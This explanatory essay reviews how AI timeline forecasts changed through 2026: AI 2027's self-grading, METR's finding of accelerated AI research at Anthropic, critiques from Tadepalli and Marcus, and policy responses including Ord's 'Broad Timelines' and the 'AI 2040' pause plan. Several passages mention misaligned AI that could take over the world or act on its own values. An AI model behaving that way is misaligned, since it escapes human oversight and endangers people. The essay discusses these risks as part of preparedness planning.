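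A preliminary estimate in July put the pace higher, at about 75%, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. But the August evaluation left out old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had clearly missed on SWE-bench, so some of the rise may come from that change. They also admitted that the scenario's section on mid-2026 had been less accurate than the one before it. China had apparently not merged its AI projects or given them the priority the story describes. They were most wrong about public attention, as AI had not become nearly as prominent in surveys as they expected.

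The authors graded their own work, so a second test is useful. Epoch AI, writing with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, compared 421 people's forecasts for 2025 with the results. These forecasters expected a lot from AI, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
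|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
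| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

People who expect fast progress can therefore be about right on benchmarks, far too low on revenue and far too high on public concern. For the dispute over the delay, the most useful result is that respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since a year of results did not show which group was more accurate, a revision at the end of that year could hardly settle the argument between them.

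Epoch AI also cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become more impressive at the speed people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the speed people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought the survey largely supported this, except possibly on revenue, which would be a large exception.

AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, but most other forecasts underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too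 optimistic. According to Todd, assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well. A forecast can miss its date by a year or two and still be more accurate than most others, but the January coverage did not make this comparison.

### The dates come back

Kokotajlo and colleagues first shortened their timelines again on 2 April 2026. They cited faster growth in time horizons, how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, and Claude Code's annualised revenue, which had passed $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after the product's release. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who had predicted early automation and were now repeating that prediction more firmly, both in public and in private. Their medians for AGI and the Automated Coder (AC) moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for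 AGI was now about mid-2029, so any agreement he had with Marcus about AGI this decade had lasted about five months.

Kokotajlo also used the coding-uplift method that the group added in August. He estimated that AI was already making programmers 2 times as fast, and assumed that the excess over 1 would double every five months. He also assumed that an AC would require programmers to work 20 times as fast, so the excess had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months and gives May 2028. The time-horizon and revenue methods gave him almost the same date, which gave him some confidence in the result. However, he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

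The August update also changed the group's forecasts to assume a world that develops AI as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it. Lifland and his co-authors said they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had already been forecasting on that basis. The change still affects comparisons between January's dates and November's, because some of the friction Murray described now falls outside the forecast.

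The forecasts then shortened sharply. In an update published on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues gave medians for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that ranged from May to November 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now gave AGI, in their sense of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Press coverage changed too. On 19 November, ten months after the headlines about 2034, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, on the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligence might come as soon as 2027.

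### What METR found at Anthropic

The main reason for the jump was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that growth became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed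 that help from AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues also got 1.7, which they calculated is five months ahead of AI 2027. In their February grading, this speedup had been the quantity furthest behind.

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by that much in November. The December model had delayed the superhuman coder by five years, and about two of those years came from assuming less help from AI along the way. Less than a year later, that assumption apparently turned out to be too low, so part of the delay that sceptics cheered may have been an overcorrection.

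Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of SAR in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and an Anthropic chart of how many research tasks AI can do gave late 2027. They also reran their old model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure of 1.7, which gave February 2027. That date moved later when they also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

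The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them draw on data from Anthropic or on METR's report about it. The filtered model also relies on the few simulations that got November right. They came from a model that had just been badly wrong, and they may have been right for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

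METR was less sure of its finding than many of its readers were. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. The next table applies METR's 80%, and a more cautious 50%, to each of those figures.

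| Overall pace compared with the past | Due to AI, if AI's share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

Only the lower two rows would justify a jump like November's. Outsiders can't easily check which row is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

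Marcus complained in his November 2025 post that AI 2027 was practically marketing for companies that want investors to believe AGI is near. The same could be said of these figures. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR takes no payment for such work, and it disclosed the redactions. Anthropic's chief executive also spent part of the same period calling for the industry to slow down.

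Others read the report much as Lifland and colleagues did. A day before their update, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI by itself) less than a year away. He saw no clear bottleneck, but acknowledged that one might appear or that the estimates might be wrong. METR's work on publicly available models also suggested rapid progress, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

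### The case against 2027

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but on 22 November he partly changed his mind. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) makes the most careful argument against the new dates.

Tadepalli begins with the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, and he points out that this isn't evidence about what happens next. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that an excellent AI researcher can quickly become an excellent lawyer, general or manager, because the data for those jobs has to come from the outside world, and nothing in METR's report should change their minds. This objection is sound, and it counts against the 35% to 65% forecast for TED-AI much more than against the forecast for SAR.

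Tadepalli also objects that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training but not in that used for experiments. He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which raising experimental compute to twice its trend level makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly did increase its experimental compute, since a company has a strong reason to give researchers more compute when they become more productive. That is plausible, but if a company buys more compute because AI has made its researchers faster, the resulting progress is partly due to AI, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

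He also distrusts what employees say about their own speed. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups reached 12 times in October 2026. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli's explainer had used a figure of 7 to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration. He now thinks 7 is absurd. His calculation fits a square-root rule, on which quadrupling the number of researchers does as much as doubling everyone's speed. Under that rule, one researcher working 7 times as fast is worth 49 working at normal speed, so the company should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its AI.

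OpenAI had asked its staff a similar question, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that is a speed-up of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3 times. In Greenblatt's model, that speed-up makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

The two surveys asked different questions, however. OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already capable, so their answer leaves out any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be somewhat higher than the survey implies. His doubt about the figure of 7 is still convincing. People remember the week in which AI did five days' work in one day, and he admits he would have been tempted to report such a week himself.

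If the effects of Tadepalli's two alternative explanations multiply, 1.24 for experimental compute and 1.11 for faster researchers make progress about 1.4 times as fast. That matches METR's figure for all companies' models, but it is below the 1.9 for Anthropic alone and just outside the confidence interval. His explanations can therefore account for the whole acceleration only if Anthropic's own index exaggerates it. METR considered this possible because the company's earlier figures may have been too low. METR's other possible explanation for the higher figure is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

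Tadepalli's point about Google DeepMind is weaker. Many people, himself included, had stopped counting it among the leading labs because they assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better AI for research. Then its new Gemini models did very well. He takes this as evidence that a lab doesn't yet need the best AI help to lead. But AI could be speeding up all three companies at once, in which case their ranking would be poor evidence of how fast AI is progressing. He also grants that DeepMind may still be behind in models it hasn't released.

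Finally, he complains that people's reactions have been suspiciously one-sided. The AI Futures Project has a partial defence, since it had moved its dates later when the evidence or its modelling supported that, and was mocked a lot for it. Still, moving the median from the end of 2028 to mid-2027 within three months is a big change to base mainly on a report whose best evidence outsiders can't read.

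### What each sceptic has right so far

In Dubai, Marcus repeated that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and said that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, published on 7 December 2026. He may well be right about the year. By the AI Futures Project's own figures, there is a 35% to 65% chance that no TED-AI will exist by the end of 2027. His claims about Trump's term and the decade also remain open. But he was wrong to treat a change in someone else's forecast as if it were the result.

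Krishnan was right about 2025 but wrong about how the forecasts would change next. His mistake matters more than usual because he was advising the White House.

Murray's view has held up better. The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from well-specified tasks, so AI could still excel at research problems and do poorly on practical ones. The evidence for his point about social inertia is more mixed. It fits the scenario's wrong predictions about China and public attention, but not the revenue figures. It also applies less inside an AI company, where a few thousand people already want to use the technology as soon as it works.

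Papadatos made the smallest claim, and it seems to have held up best. By November the disagreement was over whether AI that can do all of AI research would soon be able to do everything else. Asking only whether "AGI" will arrive in 2027 leaves that disagreement out. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already partly addressed Papadatos's objection by defining their milestones separately, though they still write "AGI" in their charts.

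The forecasters now have more credibility at stake than when they were explaining the title. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, a reader who had trusted both sides equally should trust a sceptic who gave it a 5% chance almost twice as much as a forecaster who gave it 50%. However, the November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the forecasters are urging companies and governments to slow it. If they succeed, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher, and it would still be unclear whether they or the sceptics had judged the technology correctly.

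## Does a date in the 2030s make the matter less urgent?

A date in the 2030s makes preparing for AGI less urgent, but by much less than a delay of several years suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland still put the chance of a very early arrival at about one in ten, and many proposed preparations would take longer than the extra time. By November 2026 both men expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, but anyone who doubts those newer dates still has to decide how to plan for AGI in the 2030s.

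People often mix up two arguments for starting to prepare now. One is that AGI could come well before the median date. The other is that preparation takes a long time, which would matter even if everyone knew the exact date.

### "Add 20 years"

eWeek ran its January 2026 article under a headline about "buying humanity time". Fazl Barez, who works on AI safety at the University of Oxford, took less comfort from a later date. He told The Independent that he did not agree with AI 2027's timeline, but that AI could be "the last technology humanity ever builds" if researchers fail to solve alignment. He said that no expert really disagrees with this, though he called the timing and the likelihood open questions.

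Barez overstated the agreement. In May 2025 Marcus had pointed to thinkers such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers it deeply unlikely that AI would ever choose to enslave people. Barez's more useful point was that AI's capabilities were advancing much faster than the work on making it safe. If safety research needs twenty years at its present pace, moving AGI from three years away to five helps very little. These figures are hypothetical and do not come from Barez, and nobody knows how long alignment will take.

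He also worried that people who rely on AI will gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves. Today someone might ask a system to draft an email. Later the system might write the email according to its own values, send it and watch the inbox. A delay to superintelligence does not postpone this loss, because it starts with tools that people already use.

On 22 January Novella called the timeline a small criticism of AI 2027. He invited readers to add 20 years to the story and asked, "Does that make you feel much better?" Two sentences later he wrote that the amount of time does matter, because people need it to foresee problems and find fixes. His second point is better. Twenty extra years would be very good news if people used them that way, but the actual revision added only two to four.

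The AI Futures Project made a similar argument in its clarification of 27 January. It still believed, as it had in April 2025, that companies would eventually build AGI and superintelligence, possibly soon, and that the world should therefore prepare for this.

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (April 2025), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner described how far the debate had moved. She recalled a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a more than 10% chance of existing by 2036. At the time, people with long timelines didn't expect advanced AI for 30 years and thought preparing for it was a waste of time. Newspapers reported Lifland's January 2026 forecast as a delay, but it gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2035, which would have been an extreme view in 2016.

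A commenter on a forum copy of Toner's essay objected that timelines had become short only in technology circles. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they laughed. This is a fair description of opinion. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. But the 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that many respondents had not thought hard about either.

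Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought an early date very unlikely but was still alarmed. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, he examined Anthropic's statement to the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. He took this to mean AI that could fully automate AI research and nearly all remote white-collar work. He gave it about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, mainly because METR's trend implied much weaker AI by the end of 2026, able to finish 16-hour software tasks half the time. He still called 6% "very concerning", and he thought that such AI was more likely than not within ten years and that society was "massively underpreparing".

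That 6% is now out of date. Greenblatt had expected AI to manage software tasks about four times as long as METR's when the results were easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reported a factor of about twenty and said he now expected faster progress, though his warning had never depended on an early date.

### A one-in-ten chance

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the fullest case for planning around a range of dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as normal just because the experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. Ord thinks ministers will be tempted to make the same mistake with AI forecasts by picking whichever date suits them.

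The forecasts from around the time of the revision all included a substantial chance of arrival long before the median date.

| Forecaster | Event | Early chance | Median | Late chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | 10% by mid 2027 | Mid 2032 | 10% after 2085 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 to January 2026 | AGI, except for the early chance | 9% by the end of 2026 | December 2030 | 6% after 2050 |
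| Greenblatt, autumn 2025 | Anthropic's "powerful AI" | 6% by early 2027 | Within ten years | Not given |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned | 10% within three years | 2038 | 10% after a century |

The events differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Kokotajlo's 9% was for "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, which is too vague to score. But each of the four men gave his early event a 6% to 10% chance, although their medians differ by years.

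A precaution that helps only if AI comes early is worth taking when the chance of an early arrival, multiplied by the harm the precaution would then prevent, is greater than its cost. The harm prevented must therefore be more than twice the cost if the chance is 50%, and more than ten times the cost if it is 10%.

By this measure, the revision did make a difference. In the AI Futures Project's new model, with Lifland's inputs, a superhuman coder had only a 9% chance of arriving by the date at which the old model had put the chance at 50%. The required benefit therefore rises from 2 times the cost to about 11 times. Cheap precautions, such as better security at AI companies, are still easily justified if the possible harm is anything like the one in AI 2027. But the drop from 50% to 9% could change the answer for very expensive precautions, such as halting AI development.

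An early arrival would also leave less time to react afterwards. In 17% of the new model's simulations, AI improves itself at least as fast as in the old model's middle case. That share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this pattern was right. He suspected a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated vast computing power by then. If so, a date in the 2030s would give people longer to prepare but wouldn't make the takeoff any slower.

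Events that forecasters consider unlikely sometimes happen. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This example shows why a government shouldn't round a small chance down to zero. It doesn't prove that forecasters generally put too little probability on early dates, since people remember the surprises and forget the many unlikely things that never happened.

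### Work that takes years

The second argument doesn't depend on the chance that AGI arrives early. Suppose everyone knew that AGI would arrive in January 2035, Lifland's revised median, and that preparing for it took ten years. The work should then have started in January 2025, or in 2021 under his earlier median of 2031. The revision moves the starting date by about four years, but both dates have already passed.

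Ten years is an invented figure, but people have long expected preparation to be slow. Toner describes the older argument for preparing early, that it could take "years or decades" to do the safety research, secure the AI companies against theft and build international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to make.

The same reasoning works with uncertain dates. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by American presidential terms. In that forecast, TED-AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the term that ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Adding up the figures for the terms that pass before people finish a piece of work gives the chance that TED-AI arrives first.

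| Time the work takes | Chance of being too late if it starts in January 2026 | The same if it starts in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 28% | 63% |
| 7 years | 63% | 76% |

A three-year project is more than twice as likely to come too late if it starts in four years instead of now. Ord argues that waiting wouldn't bring certainty either, because the evidence will probably stay unclear until the events are about to happen. By then only the bluntest responses would be possible.

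Longer timelines also make slow projects more attractive. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who was sure that AGI was two years away would never start one. Ord also recalls that ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which few people had heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord thinks most governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, but that specialists in AI risk may neglect work that takes five years or more. For them, a later date is a reason to change some of their projects, though Ord stresses that nobody should slack off because of it.

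The date matters most for policies that help if transformative AI comes early but do harm if it comes late. American limits on chip exports to China may slow a rival down if it comes in 2028. If it comes in 2035, Ord warns, they may well have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. Marcus made a related complaint in May 2025, writing that AI 2027 encouraged short-term choices such as export controls over long-term research into safer kinds of AI. Policies like export controls are the best reason to think that a later date should change policy, because a government has to choose whether to restrict chips, while it can fund slow research and prepare for an emergency at the same time.

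How suddenly AI changes things may matter more than when it does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect its effects to be gradual, which would let governments learn as they go. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they debated this with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of AI 2027, who expected progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. A government facing that acceleration in 2035 might have only a year to respond, whereas the gradual change Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give it decades even if it began tomorrow. But according to Transformer, Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, things "would not be normal at all".

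### Do early dates feed the race?

Marcus agreed in May 2025 that the world "certainly" wasn't prepared for AGI, and he wanted people to act. But he argued that stories about imminent AGI were speeding up the race they were meant to slow. In his view, they served as marketing for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is near. He also thought plots about conflict with China frightened hawks in the US and China, who then gave more money and power to the companies racing fastest. By April 2026, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he also blamed such stories for governments' eagerness to seize AI and use unreliable systems in war.

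Kokotajlo and colleagues had written on AI 2027's front page that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation", and added in a footnote that they hoped its events would never happen. This defends their motives, but Marcus was complaining about the effects.

AI 2027 probably had little effect on investors, because AI companies were already making similar forecasts. Anthropic gave the White House its own forecast of powerful AI in March 2025, a month before AI 2027 came out, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had predicted AGI within about five years. The effect on governments is harder to dismiss, because the American vice president read the scenario. But Marcus doesn't identify any decision that it changed, and a reader could equally have taken the scenario as a reason to slow down.

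Like Yudkowsky, Marcus feared for the credibility of later warnings, and wrote of a "boy-who-cried wolf situation". Ord shares this worry and expects some loss of credibility in 2027, since so many outlets reported AI 2027 as a sharp prediction. He writes that academics may hope readers will take a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

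Ord's remedy is to describe the whole range. He imagines a policymaker who, after a proper explanation of Kokotajlo's forecast, sums it up as anywhere from next year to six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance of falling outside that range. Events in any single year can hardly prove such a forecast wrong, which protects the forecaster's reputation but makes the forecast harder to test. It would still be better than a headline date. The risk to credibility is a reason to stop naming single years, but it doesn't justify preparing less.

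### A plan for 2040

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own policy answer, a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland were among its six authors. *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence creates. Thomas Larsen, another author, wanted the change to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

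Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explained the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories in the world can make.
- They trace the existing chips, mostly through sales records and the huge data centers that hold them. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
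- The chips go to licensed data centers, where each country can check what the other is doing.
- Companies keep training and selling AI, but under a limit on its abilities that both countries raise at the same rate.
- In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the greatest human geniuses, keep it under heavy guard and use it to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

Alexander gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two instead of taking as long as possible. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, as the New START nuclear treaty did when it expired in 2026. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips could use them to set off its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a small group could train a dangerous system on hardware that no inspector would find.

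The plan is less hostile to growth than its critics might expect. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, the economy in the story still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Semafor's columnist agreed that the plan was far from anti-AI propaganda, but thought it read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The newsletter Faster, Please! was harsher, arguing that one absurd premise was enough to treat the whole scenario as absurd. But one absurd premise may not be enough to dismiss a whole policy proposal, because tracing chips could be useful even if the rest of the plan failed.

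A reader of the announcement argued that if American leaders came to believe superintelligence was close and dangerous, they would probably take over the AI companies. The plan instead has private companies continuing to build AI under a treaty with China. Kokotajlo accepted that the politics were difficult, but told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

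The proposal also comes close to what Marcus wanted. He had complained that AI 2027 left out the possibility of working with China, and as early as 2017 he had called for an international AI project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He also hoped that new, more transparent kinds of AI would replace language models. Alexander says the best outcome of Plan A's research would be a more mathematical kind of AI whose safety people could prove.

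To reach 2040, however, governments would have to act in the 2020s. Alexander estimated in July 2026 that the technology for monitoring the data centers would take one to two years to get ready, so mid-2027 at the earliest. In November, Lifland and colleagues, whose own forecasts now pointed to 2027, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause that month, to last until alignment and security were in much better shape.
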